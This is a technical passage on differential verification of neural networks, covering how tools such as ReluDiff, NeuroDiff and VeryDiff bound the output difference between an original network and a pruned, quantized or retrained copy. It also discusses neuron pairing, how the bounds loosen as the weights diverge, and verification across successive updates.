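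The device runs only f', so it can't check whether f is confident enough for the guarantee to apply to a given input. But difference bounds work in both directions, so the device can check the scores of f' instead. If no score changes by more than 1 anywhere in the region, then whenever the top class in f' leads every other class by more than 2, f ranks the same class first.

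## What structural similarity requires: pairing the right neurons

A bound on Δ means something only once each neuron in f has a partner in f'. Paulsen and colleagues choose partners by position, so the third neuron of a layer in f goes with the third neuron of that layer in f'. For a copy with truncated weights this is plainly right, and the tools never check it. When a tool compares two runs of a single network, as Fukuda and colleagues do, each neuron is its own partner. For other pairs of networks, much depends on what "similar" means:

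- Two networks have the same layout if they have equally many layers and equally many neurons in each. The tools need this, because otherwise some neurons have no partner.
- They have close weights if W' − W is small for neurons in the same position. A proof is sound without this, but the bounds are tight only with it.
- They compute the same function if their outputs agree on every input. This is roughly what the user wants to prove, and on its own it does nothing to tighten the bounds.

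Although close weights lead to similar functions, two networks can compute similar functions with very different weights. Two small examples show what happens when the weights differ this much. In both, f' computes exactly the same function as f, so the true difference is zero everywhere.

### A swapped copy and a rescaled copy

Let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], and let f' be the same network with its two hidden neurons in the opposite order. Pairing by position then compares ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x):

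| Hidden neuron | Input in f | Input in f' | Δ before the ReLU | ReluDiff's bound after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | −x | −2x | [−1, 1] |
| 2 | −x | x | 2x | [−1, 1] |

The output adds the two neurons, so ReluDiff's final bound on the difference is [−2, 2]. Computing separate intervals gives [0, 2] for each network, and subtracting them gives the same bound.

In the identity for changed weights, W'Δ + (W' − W)n, the term (W' − W)n creates a difference of −2x at neuron 1, whose weight is 1 in f and −1 in f'. This difference can be twice as large as any value in either network. The output weights are the same in both networks, so they add no new difference, but the earlier differences pass through. After the ReLUs the true differences are exactly −x and x, which would cancel, but ReluDiff has already replaced both with plain numbers because all four neurons are unstable.

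Sloped bounds don't help here. NeuroDiff's planes put the difference at neuron 1 between −x − 1 and −x + 1, and the difference at neuron 2 between x − 1 and x + 1. The x terms cancel in the sum, but the constant terms again add up to the interval [−2, 2].

In the other example, f(x) = ReLU(x) and f'(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(2x), again on [−1, 1]. Each network has one hidden neuron, so the pairing can't be wrong. But the incoming weight has doubled and the outgoing weight has halved. The difference before the ReLU is x, and ReluDiff's tightened rule bounds it by [−1, 1] afterwards. At the output, the identity gives

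0.5 · [−1, 1] − 0.5 · [0, 1] = [−1, 0.5].

This is a small improvement on the [−1, 1] that separate intervals give, but the true difference is zero. ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x) on every input, so the two terms in the identity cancel exactly. The tool's bound doesn't reflect this cancellation because the tool bounds the terms one at a time.

Working through the rules of the other tools gives the following bounds for the two examples:

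| Method | Swapped neurons | Rescaled neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| ReluDiff, tightened rule | [−2, 2] | [−1, 0.5] |
| NeuroDiff's planes | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.25] |
| VeryDiff, difference bounds | [−2, 2] | [−1, 0.5] |
| VeryDiff, plain subtraction | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| True difference | 0 | 0 |

In both examples, VeryDiff would do better with its difference rules switched off. The reason is easiest to see with plain intervals. If the bound on Δ is no tighter than the range of n' minus the range of n, the identity multiplies the uncertainty in n by |W'| + |W' − W|. Separate bounds multiply it by |W|, which is never larger. Difference bounds therefore help only if Δ has a much narrower range than n. When the paired neurons are unrelated, Δ doesn't have a much narrower range, and W' − W isn't small either. If two weight vectors have the same length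 and are roughly perpendicular, their difference is about 1.4 times as long as each of them.

ReluDiff's bound widens gradually as the rescaling factor grows. With a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, the bound is [−0.18, 0.09], and with a factor of 100 it is [−1, 0.99].

Cutting the region at x = 0 solves both examples. Every neuron is stable on each half, so the tools keep exact formulas, which cancel no matter how the neurons are paired. A wrong pairing therefore hurts only at unstable neurons. But with hundreds of inputs, many neurons remain unstable after cutting, and a wrong pairing makes the error at each of them comparable to the neurons' own values instead of the small difference between correctly paired neurons.

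### Which modifications keep the pairing

Rounding the weights and pruning edges both leave every neuron in its place. Brief fine-tuning also preserves the pairing, because training starts from the weights of f and changes them in small steps, without swapping neurons. Longer training can make paired neurons differ more, but they remain the natural pairs.

Paulsen and Wang also suggest comparing networks with the same layout and slightly different training data, though they did not test this. Whether it works should depend on the second network's initial weights. If training starts from the first network's weights, the neurons probably stay paired. If it starts from fresh random weights, there is no reason to expect the neuron that detects a given pattern to end up in the same position.

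Removing whole neurons makes pairing harder, mostly because the remaining neurons are renumbered. A pruning program usually writes smaller weight matrices, so every neuron after a deleted one moves up. If the program deletes the third of 50 neurons, 47 of the other 49 change position, and pairing by position matches those 47 with the wrong partners.

VeriPrune, a method by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), fixes this with "virtual node completing". Teuber and colleagues, who use it for layers of unequal width, describe it as filling the thinner layer with rows of zeros. This doesn't change f' as long as the added biases are also zero. Each row has to go where the missing neuron was, and the next layer's matrix needs an extra column in the same position. VeriPrune verified 1,067 of 1,272 properties on 49 networks.

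Wang and colleagues present this as removing a restriction of earlier tools, and *SimCert* likewise calls ReluDiff and NeuroDiff incompatible with the changes that pruning makes. Those tools are incompatible with the files a pruning program produces, but their method is hardly incompatible with pruning itself. Paulsen and Wang had already allowed for removed neurons in 2020, also using zero weights.

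Padding restores the layout but can't make the weights close at the removed neuron, where the two networks differ by the neuron's entire output, with a minus sign. The padded neuron's outgoing weights can take any value because they only multiply zero. *SimCert* keeps the original ones, so W' − W is zero and the lost output enters the next layer through a single term. It does this for all the weights in an affected layer, which is valid only if pruning left the surviving weights unchanged. After retraining, a tool has to use the actual weights.

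*SimCert* also gives some evidence that this works on larger networks than those in the earlier comparisons. It tests a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons and lets 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. With 1% of the network pruned, NeuroDiff's bounds guarantee that the outputs differ by at most 0.015 as long as none of those pixels changes by more than 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 15% pruned and a looser tolerance of 0.12, each pixel can change by up to 0.37.

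Some modifications, such as distillation, leave no neuron pairing to restore. Distillation trains a new and usually smaller network to imitate the outputs of f. The new network's hidden neurons don't come from those of f, and adding zero rows would only pair the surplus neurons with empty ones. *SimCert* leaves distillation to future work. Equivalence checkers that don't pair neurons, such as NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, can still handle it.

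A changed number of layers is just as bad. Pass-through layers like those of Habeeb and colleagues can make the depths equal, but each added layer is then paired with a layer of f that changes its input, so W' − W is about as large as the weights themselves.

Even an exact compression can lead to a loose bound. *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Romanello and Piazza, 2024) proposes a pruning method that preserves a network's exact behaviour, based on lumpability, a concept for simplifying Markov chains. A small example of an exact reduction is ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), which equals 3 · ReLU(x), so one hidden neuron can replace two. For x in [−1, 1], padding the smaller network with a zero neuron and applying ReluDiff's rules bounds the difference by [−2, 2], even though the two networks agree on every input. Rounding the weights of f to two decimals would have given a far tighter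 bound.

### Reordering the neurons first

When f' has the right layout but its neurons are in the wrong order, one can reorder them before the analysis. Let P be a matrix that rearranges the neurons of one hidden layer. One replaces that layer's weights W' and biases b' with PW' and Pb', and multiplies the next layer's weight matrix by Pᵀ on the right so that its columns follow the same rearrangement. The network's output stays the same for every input. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each has more than 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orderings.

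The reordered network computes exactly f', so any bound on its difference from f is also a bound on f' − f. A poor matching therefore makes the bound looser but leaves the proof sound, so a fast heuristic is good enough for choosing the matching.

Such heuristics exist, but for a different purpose. Researchers who merge models want to average the weights of two networks, which works badly if the averaged neurons do different jobs. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe three ways to find a good order. The most expensive learns the order during a training loop. The other two are simpler:

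- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs neurons that respond alike. For each layer, it looks for the order that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the responses. This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly.
- Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order that maximizes the overlap between the two sets of weights, meaning the sum of the products of corresponding weights.

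Weight matching is harder because reordering a layer changes both its incoming and its outgoing weights, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard with more than one hidden layer. Their algorithm optimizes one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing improves, which typically takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) uses the same algorithm to align two pretrained foundation models, so network size is a much smaller obstacle for matching than for verification.

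Weight matching immediately finds the right pairing for the swapped copy. In the given order, the incoming weights contribute 1 · (−1) + (−1) · 1 = −2 to the overlap and the outgoing weights contribute 2, for a total of 0. Swapping the neurons raises the total to 4. The two networks then have identical weights, so Δ is zero in every layer and the bound on the output difference shrinks from [−2, 2] to [0, 0] without any cuts.

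Reordering can't help the rescaled copy, which has only one hidden neuron, and Ainsworth and colleagues note that rescaling is a separate symmetry. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) handles it by normalizing both networks before matching their neurons. In the example, halving the incoming weight of f' and doubling the outgoing one turns f' into f. This works for any positive factor, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) when c is positive. Unlike reordering, rescaling can introduce rounding error, for example when a weight is divided by 3, and the proof would then be about a very slightly different network. A verifier would have to add that error to its bound or use only powers of two as factors.

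Pairing seems most promising when one network is a modified copy of the other and the original order of its neurons has been lost, for instance because a pruning program sorted them by importance. *Find the Lady* (2023) recovers the original positions after an unknown permutation by comparing the directions of the neurons' weight vectors. In the trained network it examines, different neurons' weight vectors point in clearly different directions, so the right partner is easy to identify. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares the regions of input space in which neurons are active, and also covers layers from networks with similar but not identical architectures. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its active region, so this method should recognise ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) as partners.

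Pairing neurons is less likely to give tight bounds when the networks were trained independently. Ainsworth and colleagues test a match by averaging the weights of f and the reordered f' in varying proportions and measuring how much worse the resulting networks perform than the two originals. Matching eliminated this gap for MNIST classifiers and reduced it by 67% on ImageNet, a much harder image collection. The gap remained for relatively thin networks, which may matter for ACAS Xu, whose hidden layers have only 50 neurons each. A merged model also only has to perform well on typical data, whereas tight difference bounds require paired neurons to nearly agree on every input in the region. Two networks may therefore be similar enough to average but have weights too far apart for tight bounds.

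No published verifier appears to reorder neurons before comparing two networks, so the benefit on trained networks is untested. The experiment would take little compute, since the neurons need to be matched only once for each pair of networks, and the same matching works for every input region. The size of W' − W after matching would show, before the verifier is run, whether the weights are close enough for differential verification to help much.

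## How the advantage shrinks as the weights diverge

Once each neuron is matched with the right neuron in the other network, the tightness of difference bounds depends mainly on how far apart the weights are. Difference bounds start at zero for identical networks and widen as W' − W grows, while separate bounds don't depend on this distance. At some distance, difference bounds must therefore stop being tighter than separate bounds, and a short calculation shows roughly where.

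### How a difference grows from layer to layer

Let rₖ be an upper bound on the difference between the two networks at any neuron after layer k, and let mₖ be an upper bound on the absolute value of any neuron in f after that layer. The size of a weight matrix, ‖W‖, is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. If every value entering the layer is at most m in absolute value, every value leaving it is at most ‖W‖ · m.

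In the exact identity, W'Δ + (W' − W)n, the inherited part is then at most ‖W'ₖ‖ · rₖ₋₁ and the new part at most ‖W'ₖ − Wₖ‖ · mₖ₋₁. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the same limit holds after it:

**rₖ ≤ ‖W'ₖ‖ · rₖ₋₁ + ‖W'ₖ − Wₖ‖ · mₖ₋₁**

Changed biases would add their largest change to the right-hand side. Both networks receive the same input, so r₀ is zero. Substituting each layer's limit into the next gives, for three layers,

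r₃ ≤ ‖W'₃‖ · ‖W'₂‖ · ‖W'₁ − W₁‖ · m₀ + ‖W'₃‖ · ‖W'₂ − W₂‖ · m₁ + ‖W'₃ − W₃‖ · m₂.

A network with L layers has L such terms. Each term is the change in one layer's weights, multiplied by the values entering that layer and by the sizes of all later matrices in f'.

The table shows a worst-case example in which both networks have six layers and no biases. All weight matrices in both networks have size 2, and the inputs are at most 1. Each W' − W has size 2η, so η is the relative change in the weights. The gain in the last column is the separate bound divided by the difference bound.

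| Layer | Largest value entering | New difference | Inherited difference | Difference bound | Separate bound | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2η | 0 | 2η | 4 | 2/η |
| 2 | 2 | 4η | 4η | 8η | 8 | 1/η |
| 3 | 4 | 8η | 16η | 24η | 16 | 0.67/η |
| 4 | 8 | 16η | 48η | 64η | 32 | 0.5/η |
| 5 | 16 | 32η | 128η | 160η | 64 | 0.4/η |
| 6 | 32 | 64η | 320η | 384η | 128 | 0.33/η |

At η = 0.001, the difference bound is 0.384, which is about 333 times as tight as the separate bound of 128. At η = 0.01 it is about 33 times as tight, and at η = 1/3 the two bounds are equal. For larger η, the difference bound is looser than the separate bound, even though the separate bound ignores the similarity of the networks.

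The gain does not depend on the size of the matrices, because larger weights widen both bounds by the same factor. With L layers of size s, the difference bound is L · s^L · η and the separate bound is 2 · s^L, so the gain is 2/(Lη). The gain falls with depth because each additional layer adds another difference.

A simple network can nearly reach the bound of 384η when η is small. Let f be a chain of six single neurons, each with a weight of 2, and let f' be the same chain with weights of 2(1 − η). For an input of 1, the outputs differ by 64 · (1 − (1 − η)⁶). At η = 0.001 this difference is 0.383, compared with a bound of 0.384.

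### What η is for a real modification

The 16-bit truncation in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff experiments changes nearly every weight by less than 0.1%, so η is below 0.001. For pruning, η depends on which weights go. If a program deletes weights at random, removing 10% of them takes away about 10% of the sum. If it deletes the smallest ones, it takes away far less. Suppose the absolute weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The smallest fraction p of them then makes up only p² of the total:

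| Smallest weights removed | η | Gain with six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | about 33 |
| 21% | 0.044 | about 8 |
| 51% | 0.26 | about 1.3 |

Retraining adds to η less visibly, because the worst case adds up the changes in all of a neuron's weights. If training moves each of 1,024 incoming weights by only 0.001, the changes add up to about 1, twice as much as deleting a single weight of 0.5 would add. On a typical input most of these small changes cancel, which helps explain how a retrained network can keep its accuracy and still be hard to verify.

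The calculation overestimates the effect of removing neurons because it uses only one number for each layer. Suppose a layer has 50 neurons with values up to 1, and each neuron in the next layer has 50 incoming weights of size 0.04. Removing one neuron creates a difference of up to 1, which the formula multiplies by the matrix size of 2, but no neuron in the next layer can change by more than 0.04. The tools avoid this overestimate by keeping a separate bound for every pair of neurons. They also keep formulas in which differences from different layers can cancel, so the crossover at η = 1/3 is not a prediction for any of them.

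### The crossover at one pair of neurons

The same crossover occurs inside the rules for a pair of ReLUs, where one can calculate it exactly. Suppose both neurons are unstable, with inputs in [−1, 1] whose difference Δ lies in [−d, d]. Their outputs can differ by as much as d, but never by more than 1, because both outputs lie in [0, 1].

ReluDiff's tightened rule gives exactly this because it takes the smaller of the two limits. The general rules printed for NeuroDiff and VeryDiff use only the range of Δ and give ±d. The last two columns of the table show what a tool gets without difference bounds, either by subtracting the output ranges or by subtracting sloped formulas. The column for sloped formulas covers the case where the formulas for the two inputs also differ by at most d.

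| d | True limit | ReluDiff | NeuroDiff and VeryDiff | Ranges subtracted | Sloped formulas subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The bounds from all methods meet at d = 1. Among the sloped methods, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff put the new difference within d/2 of the line 0.5Δ. Subtracting the sloped bounds of two separate networks gives the same line but an error of 1/2, so the difference rule's error is smaller by a factor of 1/d when d is below 1. For neurons with inputs in [−h, h], the crossover moves to d = h, so the difference rules help as long as two partners differ by less than the largest value that either can take.

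A large d can come from pairing the wrong neurons, as with the swapped copy, but correctly paired neurons can also have a large d if enough differences accumulate in earlier layers.

A tool could avoid the loss by keeping whichever bound is tighter. If the bounds are numerical intervals, it can take their overlap, since both contain the true difference. ReluDiff's minimum and maximum have the same effect. Formulas are harder to combine because the smaller of two linear formulas is usually not linear. The tool therefore has to pick one at each pair of neurons, for example the one with the smaller error. This can loosen the bounds in later layers, since the rejected formula may contain terms that would have cancelled in the next layer.

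Taking the overlap at the output is safe because nothing is left to cancel there. VeryDiff already has the zonotopes for f and f', and subtracting one from the other takes little computation. For the swapped and rescaled copies in the previous section, the overlap would have tightened VeryDiff's bounds to those from plain subtraction. But Teuber and colleagues use only the range of the third zonotope to check ε-equivalence, although their linear program for Top-1 claims already combines all three zonotopes.

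### Why the bounds loosen

A loose result doesn't show its cause, and the remedies differ.

One cause is the new difference that each changed layer creates. This difference grows with the weight change and with the values entering the layer, and it is the only cause that disappears when the weights are equal. If only one of the six layers in the illustration changes, no matter which, the final bound is 64η instead of 384η. A team that wants to prove that a modified network stays close to the original therefore has a reason to restrict pruning or retraining to a few layers.

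Amplification can also prevent a proof. A difference of 2η from the first layer becomes 64η at the output, because five more layers each double it. Amplification widens bounds computed separately for each network just as much, so it doesn't reduce the gain from differential verification. But for a fixed ε, the proof succeeds only if the bound on the difference is no larger than ε, however much tighter it is than the separate bounds. Training with a penalty on large weights should help limit amplification.

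Unstable neurons cause a third kind of looseness, which depends on the input region as well as on the weights. In their single-pass test, Paulsen and Wang enlarged the region without changing either network. When they raised the allowed change per pixel from 3 grey levels to 8, a 2.7-fold increase, NeuroDiff's average bound grew 6.5-fold. If every neuron had stayed on or off throughout the region, f' − f would have been a linear function of the input, and its largest value could have grown at most 2.7-fold. The rest of the growth comes from neurons that became unstable and from the errors they passed on.

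Weight changes make this worse by putting more pairs of corresponding neurons into different states. If a neuron is always on in f but unstable in f', VeryDiff adds an error that depends on how far the neuron in f' can drop below zero. If that neuron's largest value is 10, the error is 0.05 when its lowest value is −0.1 and 1.67 when its lowest value is −5.

The advantage of difference bounds over plain subtraction grows with the size of the region and shrinks with the size of the weight change. A larger region loosens both kinds of bounds, but plain subtraction fails first. On the MNIST questions, Teuber and colleagues found that it stopped working entirely for the larger regions, while difference bounds still led to proofs. A larger weight change loosens only the difference bounds.

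### Speedup by weight distance

The most direct measurement is in an appendix to the VeryDiff paper, where Teuber and colleagues used their rice classifiers. Three networks had two hidden layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons, and one had four layers of 40. The researchers then made two sets of copies:

- For the first set they removed 10 to 50% of the neurons and did nothing else.
- For the second they removed 10 to 90% and retrained each copy for five passes through the data.

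The originals classify about 93% of the grains correctly. Without retraining, the copies lost accuracy only when half their neurons were removed. With retraining, even copies that had lost 90% of their neurons recovered to between 92 and 93%. Nearly all the copies were therefore as good as the originals by the usual measure, accuracy, although some had weights much further from the originals' than others.

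Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with difference bounds and with plain subtraction on claims of δ-Top-1 equivalence, using boxes of 0.5 to 3 standard deviations and allowing ten minutes per claim. For the claims that both versions proved, they plotted the speedup from difference bounds against the absolute difference between the weight matrices. Difference bounds did best when the weights differed by less than 100. Below 20, the median speedup was more than 100-fold, and some speedups exceeded 1,000-fold.

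This agrees in direction with the calculation above, but the thresholds of 20 and 100 don't apply to other networks. The distance appears to be a total over all weights, so it grows with the size of the network. A distance of 20 is an average change of 0.034 per weight in the smallest rice network, which has 580 weights, but only 0.003 in the one with two layers of 80, which has 7,120. Comparing networks of different sizes would require a relative measure like η.

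The plot also mixes several influences. Teuber and colleagues report that higher pruning rates, further training and pruning in more layers increase the distance. Deeper networks have more layers to prune. Speedups on the jet classifiers also shrank as the confidence threshold δ approached 1. An experiment that varied only the distance, with one network, one region and one threshold, would show its effect more clearly.

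The plot covers only questions that both versions proved, so it leaves out the proofs that needed difference bounds. Their share also fell, from 16% of VeryDiff's proofs without retraining to 2% with it. But the retrained copies had lost up to 90% of their neurons instead of 50%, so the drop isn't due to retraining alone.

On both the rice networks and the jet classifiers, the benefit was smaller with four hidden layers than with two. Teuber and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight difference that four layers accumulate, and possibly to a stronger "wrapping effect", the build-up of approximation errors from layer to layer. They suggest that teams planning to verify their copies make networks wider instead of deeper.

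### Pruned and retrained image classifiers

The MNIST results fit the same pattern. Difference bounds led to 15 times as many proofs of ε-equivalence as plain subtraction after light pruning, and 4.6 times as many after heavier pruning and retraining. The two comparisons use different networks, so weight distance may not explain the whole drop. Still, the 4.6-fold lead is substantial and shows that difference bounds can still help after a network has been retrained with gradient descent.

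Running time is the exception. On questions that both versions settled, the median speedup from difference bounds was 5.1 for the retrained networks and 0.9 for the network that was only pruned, the opposite of what we would expect from the weight distances. But these medians include refuted claims, where tighter bounds help little. Plain subtraction proved only 23 claims about the pruned network, so at most 23 of the questions that both versions settled for that network can be proofs. The number of proofs is therefore a better guide to the advantage than running time.

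Quantization fits the pattern too, since carrying the difference helped QEBVerif far more with 8 bits than with 4.

### When the claim itself becomes false

The discussion so far concerns true claims that a tool fails to prove. As the weights diverge, more claims become false, and this can happen long before difference bounds lose their advantage. In the chain of six neurons, the outputs differ by more than 1 once η exceeds about 0.0026. At that point the difference bound is still 128 times as tight as the separate bound. A better analysis could not prove ε-equivalence for ε = 1, because the claim is no longer true.

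A modification can reach this stage quickly, as it did with the jet classifiers. Most of the 17 copies with accuracy below 60% were among the more heavily pruned ones.

| Neurons removed | Copies with accuracy below 60% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 8 |
| 20% | 1 of 8 |
| 30% | 4 of 8 |
| 40% | 5 of 8 |
| 50% | 7 of 8 |

If accuracy falls from 75% to 46%, the two networks must disagree on at least 29% of the test jets. The accuracy of the network with four layers of 20 neurons hardly changed at 20% pruning but fell to about 35% at 30% pruning. The network with two layers of 40 neurons kept its accuracy up to 40% pruning. The pruning rate at which it becomes hopeless to claim that the two networks nearly agree therefore varies by network, and running a test set identifies the worst cases in seconds.

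For subtler cases, searching for a counterexample is the only useful step. On the jet classifiers, VeryDiff immediately found a valid counterexample for 1,375 of the 1,427 false claims. For the other 52, it first found inputs where the classes differed but f was not confident enough for the claim to apply, then found a valid counterexample after searching further. For networks with hundreds of inputs, α,β-CROWN's attacks are the better choice.

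A user might also accept a weaker claim. *SimCert* requires the outputs to stay within ε of each other on at least a fraction γ of the region, instead of on every input. This distinguishes between copies that fail the strict test but may pose very different risks, such as one that exceeds ε on 0.5% of the inputs and another that exceeds it on 10%.

To compute such a fraction, SimCert starts from the same kind of linear formulas that NeuroDiff produces. In the paper's example, x is equally likely to be anywhere in [−1, 1], and the analysis has shown that

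0.09x − 0.45 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.03x + 0.40.

At x = −1 the lower formula is −0.54, so the formulas can't prove that the difference always stays within 0.5. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which takes into account how much the formulas vary, and concludes that the difference stays within 0.5 with a probability of at least 23.6%. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only their range, gives 13.9%. Both figures are far below the 78% of the region on which the formulas guarantee the claim, since the lower one is above −0.5 whenever x is greater than −0.56 and the upper one never exceeds 0.43. This fraction is easy to find with one input but much harder to compute with hundreds, which makes general inequalities attractive even though their bounds are looser.

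The fraction is also a share of the region's volume, or a probability under some other distribution that the user assumes. Real inputs may cluster in the part of the region where the networks disagree.

### Successive updates

A deployed network often changes more than once. Suppose a team starts with f, replaces it by f₁, then by f₂, and proves each time that the new version stays within ε of the one before. On any input in the region, the total change is at most the sum of the individual changes, so after T updates the guarantee is only

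|f_T(x) − f(x)| < T · ε.

For ACAS Xu, with the usual ε of 0.05 and scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the error bounds from twenty updates add up to the entire range of scores, so the proofs together no longer guarantee anything, even though each one is correct. Similarly, if an earlier proof shows that a score of f stays at least 0.5 away from some limit, the bounds from ten such updates add up to the whole safety margin.

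Comparing each new version directly with f avoids adding up the bounds from separate proofs. The weights of f_T are never further from those of f than the sum of the individual steps, and they may be much closer. If 25 updates of equal size move the weights in unrelated directions, the total distance is typically about five times a single step. The growth formula then gives a bound five times as wide as for one update, while adding up the separate bounds gives one 25 times as wide. If the direct comparison runs out of time, the team can compare the new version with an intermediate one instead. If f₁₀ is proved to be within 0.05 of f₅, and f₅ within 0.05 of f, then f₁₀ is within 0.1 of f.

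The claims about classes behave differently. Top-1 equivalence is transitive, so if f and f₁ always choose the same class, and f₁ and f₂ do too, then f and f₂ also always agree. δ-Top-1 equivalence isn't, because confidence can drop from one version to the next. On an input where f is 95% confident, f₁ must choose the same class but may be only 60% confident, so a guarantee for f₂ that covers only inputs where f₁ is at least 90% confident doesn't apply. For this claim, each version needs its own comparison with f.

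Researchers have also tried to prove a property of each new version separately without repeating all the work. Error doesn't accumulate across versions, because each has its own proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method for networks with the same layers that reuses the branch-and-bound splits from an earlier proof. The verifier starts with a modified version of the final set of cases from the previous network instead of the whole problem, and it chooses further splits partly by how much similar ones helped before.

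*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposes covering many updates with a single proof. The verifier replaces each weight with an interval and proves the property for every network with weights in these intervals. Later updates, however many there are, need no new analysis as long as every weight stays in its interval. But the intervals must be narrow enough for the proof to succeed, which limits how far the weights can drift.

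The growth formula uses only the sizes of the matrices and of their changes, so the limit of 384η in the illustration also holds for every f' within that distance. ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff give tighter bounds, but each run covers only one f'.

The 2021 paper also covers training that changes only the last layer. The verifier can then reuse its results for all earlier layers and recompute only the last one. Difference bounds also work best in this case, because Δ stays at zero until the last layer and no ReLU follows it.

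How much such reuse saves depends on the update. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses earlier work when the question changes but the network stays the same. It points to theoretical results on changing graphs, where a general update can force an algorithm to redo much of its work. Reuse could also help with difference bounds. After proving a claim about f₁, VeryDiff could start on f₂ with the boxes from that proof instead of the whole region. The published experiments with ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff compare one original with one modified copy at a time, so they test neither this idea nor how the bounds behave over a long chain of updates.
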